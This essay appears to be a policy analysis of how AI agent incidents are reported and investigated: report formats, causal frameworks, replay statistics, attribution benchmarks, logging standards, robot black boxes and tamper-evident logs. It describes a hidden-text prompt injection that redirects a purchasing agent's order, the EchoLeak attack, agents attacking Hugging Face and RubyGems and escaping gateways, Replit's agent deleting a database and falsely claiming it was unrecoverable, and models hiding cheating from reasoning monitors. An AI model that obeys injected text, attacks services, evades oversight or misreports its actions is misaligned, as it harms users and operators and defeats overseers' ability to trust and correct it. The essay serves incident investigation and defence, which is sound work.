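The main objection to starting with a format is that people will fill it with guesses. One of the OECD's seven mandatory elements is how the AI system relates to the incident. Submitters may choose several options, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, and human error. The theatre manager chose "direct cause" on the first day, after seeing only the bank statement. The software supplier might have chosen "human error", because the theatre's approval rule had a gap. Both choices are defensible, but each puts most of the blame on somebody else.

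A single doubtful entry does little harm, but an analyst who adds up thousands of them will get percentages that look precise but are based on first impressions. Even careful curators struggle with simpler questions than what caused an incident. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI system's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

The Hugging Face breach shows how wrong an early entry could be. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and even the later investigations disagreed about the motive. A form completed in July could have recorded the harm quite well, but its section on cause would have contained little of value.

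Some incidents may also not require a report at all. California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation. GovAI wants such investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and it wants rules on what data developers must preserve. It treats reporting as one part of a system that must also establish what happened and check that the problem has been fixed.

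Supporters of a common format never claimed it could prove causes, which is a good reply to the charge of guesswork. The reports help people decide what to investigate. Even if all three theatre managers were wrong about the cause, comparing their reports would still lead to the supplier, because the comparison depends on the product and the type of error. An investigator with time for only one of a hundred cases would choose much better if the reports were comparable.

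The format could also make it harder to mistake a guess for a finding. Next to each stated cause, a report could have fields for who reached that conclusion, what evidence they used, and whether the cause is suspected or confirmed. "Unknown" would be an acceptable answer. The European Commission's template already separates likely causes from definitive ones. An auditor could check these fields without judging whether the conclusion was right.

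A harder problem is that nobody yet knows all the questions a report form should include. METR concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they were mistaken about how an automated scorer worked, and a form drafted before July would almost certainly not have had a field for that. Backward compatibility makes it easy to add elements to ISO/IEC 25870 later but awkward to change or remove existing ones. This is a reason to settle the elements for dates, products and harm now and treat those for causes as provisional.

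Somebody also has to revisit the report after an investigation. If the theatre manager's first entry stays in the database, later readers will keep counting it as an agent malfunction, whatever the investigator found. The draft does not cover how to operate a reporting system, so the duty to correct old entries would have to come from a law, a contract or another standard.

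## The case for a method of finding causes made for agents

An agent can buy the wrong goods even when every component works: the browser fetches the page, the model produces a valid order, and the payment tool pays for it. An investigator who looks only for a broken part, as one might with a failed pump, will find nothing or will settle for "the model made a mistake". Neither result explains why the agent chose that order over the right one. Supporters of a method made for agents think answering that question needs its own procedure, because an agent picks its steps as it goes.

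Some older methods include a similar question. In CAST, for example, the investigator asks what each controller took to be true. The investigator can find out by interviewing a plant operator or reading a relay's wiring diagram, but neither works for a language model, whose choice depends on its training, its instructions and all the text it has read so far in the run. A bad plan can also do damage without anything breaking. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

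### Three groups of causes and the records that test them

Ezell and colleagues offer the fullest framework of this kind. They borrowed from human factors, the study of how people's errors arise from the conditions around them. One human factors scheme used in aviation has four levels of cause, from the unsafe act up to the practices of the whole organisation. Ezell and colleagues likewise treat an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes, with three groups of factors.

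An agent's system factors are its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. They are the same in every use of the agent, so one of them can cause a whole class of incidents. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, the model began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes had contributed, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

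Contextual factors depend on how the agent is being used, and include the task definition and the tools and information available. For example, a customer-support agent might give good advice until a rate limit stops it from looking up order histories, after which it gives generic advice.

Cognitive errors come last in the chain of causes. The agent fails at something the task requires, whether in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation) or not grasp that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code to handle failed payments (action). Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe observable flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like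 mind.

The list of factors is not exhaustive, and the groups overlap. For instance, a badly designed training reward is part of the system but also defines a task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to put each factor in the group that best helps them identify a remedy.

The framework only generates hypotheses, so investigators need records to test them. Ezell and colleagues divide the records into three kinds and recommend what to include in every incident report and what to keep in case an investigator asks for it.

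| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times, versions and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Details of training, tests and safeguards, and a log of changes for each version; for severe incidents, access to the system itself |
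| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

One proposal is to keep complete logs for a default period and to extend that period if an investigation begins. The period would be longer from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

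Most of these records help with only one group of factors. Investigators can use web pages and tool details to check for contextual factors, and change logs and scaffolding logs to check for system factors. For cognitive errors, Ezell and colleagues list only the agent's reasoning text, its responses and actions, the log's metadata, and whatever investigators need to run the system again. A method for explaining an agent's choices therefore relies heavily on reasoning text and reruns, and both have weaknesses.

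### A wrong order, record by record

Suppose a veterinary clinic tells its purchasing agent to buy 50 boxes of medium nitrile gloves for no more than £8 a box. The agent opens a supplier's page that contains white text on a white background, which a person would not see. The text says that medium gloves are discontinued and that automated buyers should order item S-40. The agent orders 50 boxes of S-40, which are sterile surgical gloves at £31 a box. The clinic finds the error when the delivery arrives.

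The hidden text on the page suggests a prompt injection, but it doesn't prove that the agent read the text or that the text changed the order. The investigators list the possible factors and decide in advance which record would show whether each one contributed.

| Possible factor | Record | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (contextual) | Page text as the model received it | The text arrives before the agent first mentions S-40 | The scaffolding removed the text, or the agent had already chosen S-40 |
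| Vague task (contextual) | The clinic's prompt | "Order the usual gloves" | The prompt states type, size and price |
| Substitution by the shop (contextual) | Contents of the basket before and after | The agent added medium gloves and the shop swapped them | The agent added S-40 itself |
| Too much access (contextual) | Settings of the payment tool | The agent could spend any amount without approval | The tool had a £400 limit, which a person lifted for this order |
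| Failed text filter (system) | Scaffolding logs | The filter passed the page or never ran | The filter blocked the page and a person released it |
| Model update (system) | Change log, then reruns of both versions | The old version ignores the hidden text | Both versions follow it equally often |
| Misunderstood source (cognitive) | Reasoning text and actions | The agent treats the text as the clinic's wish | The agent identifies it as an outsider's and obeys anyway |

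In this case the hidden text enters the log at step 14. At step 15 the agent first mentions S-40 in its reasoning and writes that the medium size is discontinued, so the clinic will want the replacement. The prompt was clear, the agent put S-40 in the basket itself, and the payment tool had no limit. The filter had scanned only the visible part of the page. The supplier had not updated the model for months.

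Investigators cannot tell from the log whether prompt injection caused the agent to exceed its £8 limit. The injection appears to have led to the purchase through a misunderstanding by the agent, but the hidden text had nothing to do with price, and the agent's reasoning never mentions the limit after step 9. The injection may have distracted the agent from the limit, which would call for a better filter. Or the agent might have overspent on any substitute, in which case the payment tool needs a spending limit.

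Real investigators often have less information than this. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise that the hidden commands came from an outsider, or had recognised this and complied anyway.

### Why one replay proves little

The clinic's investigators can try to settle the question by running the agent again on a copy of the shop that takes no real orders. Language models usually pick each word at random from a weighted set of options, so the same input can lead to different runs, and one replay is only a single sample of them.

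Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs. One replay has a 98% chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten replays would reveal the behaviour only about 18% of the time. The chance of missing it in all of *n* independent replays is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So the investigators need 149 replays just to see the behaviour, and more to measure its rate. If it appeared in three of the 149 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.4% to nearly 6%.

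Finding a cause also requires a comparison. The clinic's investigators make 200 replays in each of three conditions:

- With the original page, the agent orders S-40 in 58 runs (29%).
- Without the hidden text, it never does.
- With a visible and honest notice that medium gloves are out of stock and S-40 is available, it orders S-40 in 46 runs (23%).

The difference between 29% and 23% could easily be due to chance. The agent tends to overspend on a substitute no matter who suggests it, so a better filter would leave most of the problem unsolved. The clinic should put a spending limit in the payment tool.

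Such comparisons are harder when the behaviour is rare. Four wrong orders in 200 runs against none in another 200 would be weak evidence of a difference, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. With 300 runs in each condition, the same 2% rate would be expected to give six wrong orders against none, which would be fairly good evidence.

Without a comparison, investigators can easily credit a fix that did nothing. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a set of agent failures in which simply running the agent again, with no guidance, repaired 6.9% of them. It therefore measures a causal repair by the difference between success rates with and without the change. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the same idea to single steps. Its software regenerates a step with the same model, runs everything after it, and compares the spread of outcomes. So far it has been validated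 only on artificial examples with known answers.

The restored system may also differ from the original in ways nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* by replacing the model with a fixed rule, so that any difference had to come from the environment. Tools failed at random, in 5% or 20% of calls. They saved 24 states and restored several copies of each, all with the same random seed. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher. The snapshots had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the snapshots included it, all 24 matched the original run.

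Comparing replays with one another would have missed this fault, and so would checking only the final result, which was the same in every condition. An investigator has to compare a replay with the original record, step by step. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the question of which reconstructed runs are fit for analysis from the question of what caused the failure.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want a reporting standard to require evidence from replays for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its action. Investigators would restore a saved state, change only the part of the history in question, and let the agent continue. They could remove an error, insert one, substitute harmless text of the same length, or keep the words and change their apparent source. In one experiment they cite, changing only whether a wrong claim appeared as the model's own reasoning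 or as coming from a user, tool or memory changed models' correction rates by 23 to 93 percentage points.

This rule is sensible for serious incidents but too demanding for most minor ones. A standard could let investigators state a cause without replays if they label it as untested. When they use replays, an auditor could check the number of runs, the comparison and the match with the original record.

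None of this works if the model is no longer available. *First Hours*, a guide to the first four hours from AI Investigations, an open website for people who investigate AI incidents, warns that providers update models silently. Within weeks, it may be impossible to establish which model was running. Even when that version is still available, a customer who reaches it through the provider's servers may be unable to reproduce a run exactly. Repeating the run many times can partly make up for that, but it can't make up for a withdrawn model, because testing the successor would show only how the successor behaves.

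### The agent's own explanation

AI Investigations treats an agent's explanations of its own actions as "artifacts, not testimony". After Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, it claimed to have "panicked" and falsely said that nobody could restore the data. It had also fabricated records. AI Investigations advises responders to secure the evidence before asking the agent for an explanation, because the answer becomes part of the session's record and can influence what the people involved remember. The guide draws on public cases and, as of June 2026, nobody had tried it in a real incident.

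When a model is asked to explain an action, it produces a plausible continuation of the conversation, which may not match what led to the action. The reasoning an agent writes before acting is better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite an OpenAI finding that penalising a model in training for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour.

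Investigators can still use an agent's explanation if they treat it as a claim to test. If the clinic's agent says it bought S-40 because medium gloves were out of stock, investigators can check that premise against the shop's stock record. Replaying the run with medium gloves clearly in stock would test whether the premise made any difference. Investigators can also put the same question to many fresh copies of the agent. If the copies give six different reasons for the same order, none of those reasons deserves much weight.

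### How well software can find the decisive step

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled by experts. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three ways for a model to read each log: all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

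Part of the difficulty was that the logs in Who&When contain what agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that nobody could reliably find the cause from such a log in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from three systems, with complete records and the means to rerun each failure. A model that could search the full record found the right step 30% of the time, against 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun the system to check its guesses raised this only to 33%. An organisation with a limited budget therefore has good reason to spend first on complete logs.

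Zhang and colleagues, whose LongRCA Bench contains much longer runs, also built their own method. It first picks out suspicious steps, then compares each with the instructions the agent had received to see whether the error began at that step or earlier. The newest results are in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026). Its software starts at the final result and works back through handoffs between agents and through recurring figures or phrases. The model then reads the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline.

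| Test set | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in the original study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| TraceElephant | Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Progress on the shorter logs has been fast. Luo and colleagues' software also used 66% to 90% less text than the most accurate rival in each of their four main comparisons. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a small model and its supporting software to the job. It beat a much larger general model by 14 percentage points at naming the responsible agent on TraceElephant. Long logs remain hard. Luo and colleagues' software succeeds on only about 36% of the LongRCA runs, even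 when a guess within five steps of the right one counts as correct. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, since Luo and colleagues tested two small, cheap models and used Claude Sonnet 5.5 only on Who&When.

These scores also measure agreement with human labels, and the annotators of the long runs often disagreed with one another. Definitions of the root cause differ too. If one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues mark the checker's step. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the root cause would be the first agent's fabrication. Both definitions are reasonable, and a standard would have to choose one or require both.

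Some high scores don't depend on reading the log. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents in tests that simulate an airline and a shop. On three sets of these failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the agents had given up, and the convention was to label the point where they did so. Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for a step after which the agent could no longer succeed, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). Across other agents and tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

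By contrast, *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that in a large fraction of failed runs, one to three steps determined the wrong outcome. Its tasks involved more arithmetic, logic and web browsing, so both findings may be right. A standard should therefore let investigators record several decisive steps or none, because a compulsory field for "the decisive step" would force them to invent one in some cases.

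Software of this kind is useful for suggesting where to look first. Investigators should then test each suggestion by replay before accepting it. Evidence that the software leads to better repairs is still limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one method from 2025 whose fixes raised task success by an average of 22.4%, but Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method helps with repairs.

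### Goals or accidents

The framework of Ezell and colleagues has critics among people who want a method for agents. AI Investigations objects that it covers neither behaviour that appears to pursue a goal of the agent's own nor the weighing of rival explanations. An investigator who sorts everything into errors of observation, understanding, decision and action may describe a long, concealed effort to get round a restriction as a string of mistakes. AI Investigations proposes starting with five hypotheses and writing down what evidence would separate them:

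- The agent malfunctioned. Investigators would expect error messages or signs that the task was beyond it, and no consistent direction in its actions.
- Somebody manipulated it. There would be foreign instructions in the material it read.
- It pursued an outcome that nobody had requested. Many steps would fit together towards that outcome, and the agent might hide them or persist after correction.
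- The operator made a mistake, such as an ambiguous instruction or permissions that were too wide.
- The report is wrong. In the clinic's case, an employee might have ordered the gloves by hand.

More than one explanation can be true, as in the clinic's case, where an outsider planted the text and the operator had set no spending limit.

The objection is partly fair. Ezell and colleagues do include goals in their list of factors, which covers training that rewards seeking power and an agent that puts the wrong goal first. But they give no procedure for deciding between a wrong goal and a misunderstanding. The five hypotheses would work well as an addition to their framework, since the same records can be used to test both.

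Others worry about the opposite mistake, that investigators will read intent into the output of a statistical model. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searched public sources for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own aims, considers a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent might have an aim that conflicts with the user's, or it might have misunderstood or lost track of the instructions. The study set its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error in unclear cases, but adds that this explanation will become less plausible for some behaviour as models grow more capable.

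That default suits a survey, where it keeps the count of alarming cases conservative, but it suits an investigation less well because the wrong answer leads to the wrong repair. If an agent deleted files through misunderstanding, clearer instructions may be enough. If it would look for another way to delete them, the operator has to take away its access. An investigator who can't tell which is true should leave both hypotheses open and choose the repair that works under either, if it is practical.

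Investigators can also test whether an agent has a goal without deciding whether models have intentions. They can treat the goal as a prediction that the agent should change its actions when those actions no longer lead to the outcome it pursues. OpenAI and METR disagreed about whether the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions or to learn how the scorer worked. Investigators could rerun the agents in a sealed copy and tell them convincingly that the scorer never read their transcripts. METR's explanation would gain support if attacks then became rare, and lose some if they continued at the same rate. Either result would be a rate from a stated number of runs, which another team with access to the model could check.

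## What records must exist before anything goes wrong

Investigators can rerun an agent, trace its credentials or correct a hazard log only if somebody kept the right records before the incident. NIST, NSA and CISA make keeping evidence one of their ten practices. All four views depend on such records but differ on how much an organisation should record. A security team mostly needs records of logins, network traffic and requests to each system. Safety engineers also want sensor readings and the state of each safeguard. A report form may need only a date, a product version and a description of the harm. Explaining an agent's choice requires the most records, since Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of every tool.

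### Levels of transparency for investigators

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades transparency by level. It covers both robots and software such as chatbots. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021), written by some of the standard's drafters, explains the draft version, which IEEE later ratified, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The draft names five groups that a system should be transparent to: users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor only has to check whether the system has the feature that a level requires.

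Winfield and colleagues give the investigators' levels in shortened form, for robots only. The right-hand column adds rough equivalents for a software agent. Each level from 3 upwards includes the one before it.

| Level | What a robot needs | Rough equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Copies of the pages and messages the agent saw |
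| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements | A log of inputs, instructions and tool calls |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The agent's plans and choices, in a standard format |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Reasoning text |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log | Software for searching and replaying runs |

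Compliance with the draft is very easy to claim, because a system only has to reach level 1 for any one group. A robot with a good user manual and no recorder would comply. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and want companies to publish the level for each group. A hospital buying a robot should therefore specify in its contract the level the robot must reach for investigators.

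The right level depends on the risk. In one worked example, a fictional company chooses level 3 for a vacuum cleaner it is designing for hospitals. It considers levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, an agent that can write its own code and choose its own tools should be at level 4 or 5.

The draft gives only very general requirements for the data recorder. Level 3 was also hard to reach in 2021, because it requires a log that follows an existing standard and no logging standard covered robots in general.

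### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes the equivalent of a flight data recorder for robots and autonomous systems. It would continuously record sensor data and the machine's relevant internal state. In UWE's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield proposes that the law should require such a device in all robots and some AI systems.

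*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a draft specification for a black box in social robots, which are robots that interact with people, such as care robots. The black box holds one record about the robot, one that summarises what is stored, and many records of what the robot did. In a sample record of what a wheeled robot did, two of its eight infrared sensors show higher readings than the rest, and the decision field contains a code for turning left with the reason "obstacle detected". An investigator can check that reason against the sensor readings in the same record.

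Data flows only from the robot to the black box, so the black box cannot affect how the robot behaves. When the storage is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. The draft suggests writing movements and short-range sensor readings about every two seconds. At that rate, a black box with room for 10,000 records would hold about five and a half hours of data. If the robot kept running after an accident, staff would have to copy the data within that time.

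The draft requires only the size, date, times and checksum in records of what the robot did. Every other field is optional, including those for sensors, movements and decisions. A black box could therefore follow the draft and still fall short of level 2 in IEEE 7001.

Winfield (2022) was puzzled that there had been almost no research on investigating robot accidents, so RoboTIPS, his project with Jirotka, staged some accidents to investigate. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it from the scene, the witnesses and the log. In June 2023, investigators found out why a child's robot dog had started to misbehave, in a scenario that included a software virus.

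The project published a fuller account of a third case, from February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker in a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. After a scuffle, a colleague claims the worker used the suit's extra strength to push him. Later the worker drops a box on his face and says the suit stopped him from raising his hands.

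Two investigators, who did not know the script, had a day to establish what happened. For the scuffle, the log showed no movement of the suit's arms, which suggested that the worker had not pushed anyone. But an unplanned fault had stopped the black box from recording the muscle sensors, so the investigators had little confidence in this finding. For the dropped box, every value in the log fell to zero at the time of the accident. The investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the suit had lost power. The organisers had switched it off as part of the script.

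The zeros could come from a power failure or a broken recorder. Winfield and colleagues call them unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but later in the same paper they acknowledge the other possibility and recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Software agents need something similar, because without it an investigator cannot tell whether an agent did nothing for an hour or the logging had failed.

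The investigators also found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to plot or replay it, which level 5 requires. They would have liked to study the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they also saw a risk in doing so, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

These trials are good evidence that outsiders can use such a recorder, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps. The recorder's designers also wrote the scenarios, and no second team investigated the same accidents without the log. This comparison would be easy to do with software agents, since researchers could give many investigators the same failed run and vary how much of the record each one sees.

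### ISO/IEC 24970 and the EU's logging rules

A general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is nearly ready. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, along with an information model. An information model is a shared description of the kinds of data in a log and how they relate. With one, investigators could compare a deployer's log with a supplier's without first working out which fields correspond.

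National bodies voted on the enquiry draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). StandICT.eu lists the document as a final draft, and DIN dates the international text 2026. DIN's abstract doesn't mention the information model, but the abstract is only two lines long, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee dropped the model.

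ISO and IEC intend the standard for use with a risk management system. An organisation will therefore probably base its logging partly on risks it has already identified, which could leave gaps when something unforeseen happens. The university in the ventilation example might have logged every command to the fans but not whether the room was occupied.

CEN is processing the text in parallel as a European standard. iTeh's standards catalogue, which still listed the enquiry draft, listed its publication date as 14 June 2027, which would be less than six months before the EU's logging rules start to apply. Once it is published, the EU could recognise it as a harmonised standard for those rules.

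The AI Act's record-keeping rules cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 12, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Romero (2026), in *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate*, takes this to mean that the logging has to be part of the system or attached to it, so exporting logs by hand would not be enough. The recorded events must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation.

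The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, an amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

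A six-month retention period looks short given the incidents of 2026. Anthropic took about seven months to find the fourth of its security cases, which dated from January, and would probably have missed it if it had deleted transcripts after six months. The rules would not have applied to Anthropic's tests, and they will not apply to many ordinary agents either. An agent that buys gloves or refunds theatre tickets is probably not high-risk, so its records will depend on contracts and voluntary standards.

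### What a log entry should hold

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. A tenant writes that her boiler has come back on. In the next sentence, she adds that it cut out again an hour later, so she still needs the engineer. The agent cancels the visit. A useful log entry for the cancellation might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4118 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
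| Time | 15 January, 09:42:07 UTC | Matching the entry with the heating firm's records |
| Agent and run | Repairs agent, run 7C21 | Separating this run from others at the same time |
| Responsible party | Maintenance desk | Finding the people who set the task |
| Versions | Model, instructions, scaffolding and tools | Restoring the same system for a rerun |
| Input | Stored copy of the text the model received | Establishing what the agent had to go on |
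| Reasoning text | "The boiler is working, so the visit is unnecessary" | Suggesting an explanation to test |
| Tool call | Cancel booking 5530 | Establishing what the agent did |
| Permission | Cancellations need no approval | Checking which safeguards applied |
| Result | Heating firm confirmed the cancellation | Checking whether the action took effect |
| Previous entry's hash | 9c1e… | Detecting changes to the log |

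The input field matters most in this case. Its stored copy of the email ends after the tenant's first sentence because the scaffolding cut the email short. Without that copy, an investigator who compared the tenant's original email with the reasoning text would conclude that the model had misread the email. The association might then change the model or rewrite its instructions, and the scaffolding would keep cutting emails short.

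Investigators need to treat the reasoning text with more caution, because it may become a less complete record of why a model acted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires a log of the reasons for decisions. For a wheeled robot, "obstacle detected" can be the actual condition in its program that made it turn. An AI agent's reasoning text may leave out what decided the matter, even if the log contains all of it. A standard should not treat the presence of reasoning text as proof that the log contains the reasons. It should still require organisations to keep the text where they have it, and to record whether it is the raw text or a summary from the supplier. Inputs, tool calls and exact versions become more important,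 because investigators need them to test an explanation by rerunning the agent. Investigators should also not clear an agent of a suspected motive just because its reasoning never mentions it.

### Making tampering detectable

Someone could edit the log to hide a mistake. Organisations can make such edits detectable by chaining the entries with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one.

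1. The logging software computes the hash of the first entry.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then computes the hash of the whole second entry, including the copied hash.
3. It does the same for every later entry.
4. To check the log, someone recomputes all the hashes in order and compares them with the stored ones.

A simplified hash chain shows why an edit to the log is visible. Suppose the log contains three payments of £12, £45 and £30. The software computes each new hash by multiplying the previous hash (initially 0) by 7, adding the payment, and taking the remainder after division by 97.

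| Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| £12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| £45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 32 |
| £30 | 7 × 32 + 30 = 254 | 60 |

If somebody changes £45 to £40, the second hash becomes 27 and the third becomes 25, so neither matches its stored value. The toy function is easy to get around, since changing £45 to £142 leaves both hashes the same. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that finding such a substitute is impractical.

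Even a good hash chain does not stop a person who controls the whole log from editing an entry and recomputing every hash after it. Sending the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals, such as once an hour, makes later changes to older entries detectable because the rewritten chain will no longer match the outside copy.

The 2022 black box draft has a weaker safeguard, a non-cryptographic checksum. It catches most accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can easily compute a new checksum to match.

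Chaining also can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, like the falsified commands in some of the Hugging Face transcripts. An agent should therefore have no way to write to its own log. The software that carries out the tool calls can record them, and the systems that receive the calls can keep a second copy for comparison.

### Tracing an action back to its operator

So far the investigator has started from the agent's own log, but people outside the organisation that runs the agent usually start from the effects of its actions. For example, the heating firm might receive 30 cancellations through its website in one morning and suspect a malicious competitor. Agent attribution means linking those cancellations to the agent that made them and the organisation that runs it.

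The firm's web server records the time and network address of each request. The address may lead to a cloud company, the cloud company's records to a customer, and the customer's log to a particular agent and run. Each step needs the cooperation of another organisation, which may want a court order first, and the trail ends if any of them has deleted its records. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) mention in *Suspicious Minds* that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026, and that independent researchers later discovered this.

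Inaccurate clocks also make it harder to trace a request to one agent. If 5,000 agents share one network address and each sends a request every ten seconds, a timing uncertainty of two seconds either way leaves about 2,000 agents that could have sent a given request. Recording the destination of every request would cut this number sharply. The black box draft handles clock differences by storing the robot's time alongside the recorder's.

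Operators could make attribution much easier by labelling what their agents send. For the general public, level 1 of IEEE 7001 requires a system to identify itself as autonomous, so the heating firm would at least know it was dealing with software. But a plain-text label is easy to forge, so the operator's gateway could digitally sign each request with a secret key, and the recipient could check the signature with the matching public key. The request could carry the operator's name, a contact address and a random run number. The heating firm would then know whom to call, and only the housing association could link the run number to a tenant.

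Such a scheme would probably have helped the State Department, if Anthropic's model sent the visa forms through a connection the company controlled. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because the escaped agents could bypass the gateway. Investigators would still have needed traces like the storage account and server name.

### How much to keep

The argument for keeping everything is that nobody knows in advance which record will matter. The exoskeleton's muscle sensor readings mattered only because of a quarrel, and they were missing from the log. A log that starts with the first visible symptom may also miss an error made dozens of steps earlier.

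Cost is the weakest objection, at least for text. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in its widest review. If they averaged one megabyte each, they would fill 481 terabytes and cost roughly $10,000 a month to store, at a typical cloud price of about two US cents per gigabyte a month. That is little for a large developer, and a housing association would have far fewer transcripts to store. Reviewing transcripts costs much more than storing them. Video takes up more space than text. In the black box draft's example, a camera frame takes 307,200 bytes, so a robot that saved one every ten seconds would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day.

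Privacy is a stronger objection. The repairs agent's log contains tenants' emails, which may mention illness, debts or when a home is empty. European data protection law limits how long an organisation can keep such data, and the tenants never agreed to have it stored for an investigation that may never happen. Winfield and colleagues recognise that transparency conflicts with privacy. Their fictional hospital vacuum cleaner logs no personal data, but a repairs agent could hardly follow that rule, because most of its inputs contain personal data.

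They also acknowledge a conflict with security, since keeping a system's workings hidden is often a first line of defence. A complete log is an attractive target for thieves because it gathers instructions, customer data and sometimes passwords in one place. Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect, and a competitor could learn a lot from a model's raw reasoning or a carefully written system prompt. These are good reasons to limit who can read the records rather than delete them. A supplier could keep the sensitive parts itself and agree by contract to show them to an investigator in confidence.

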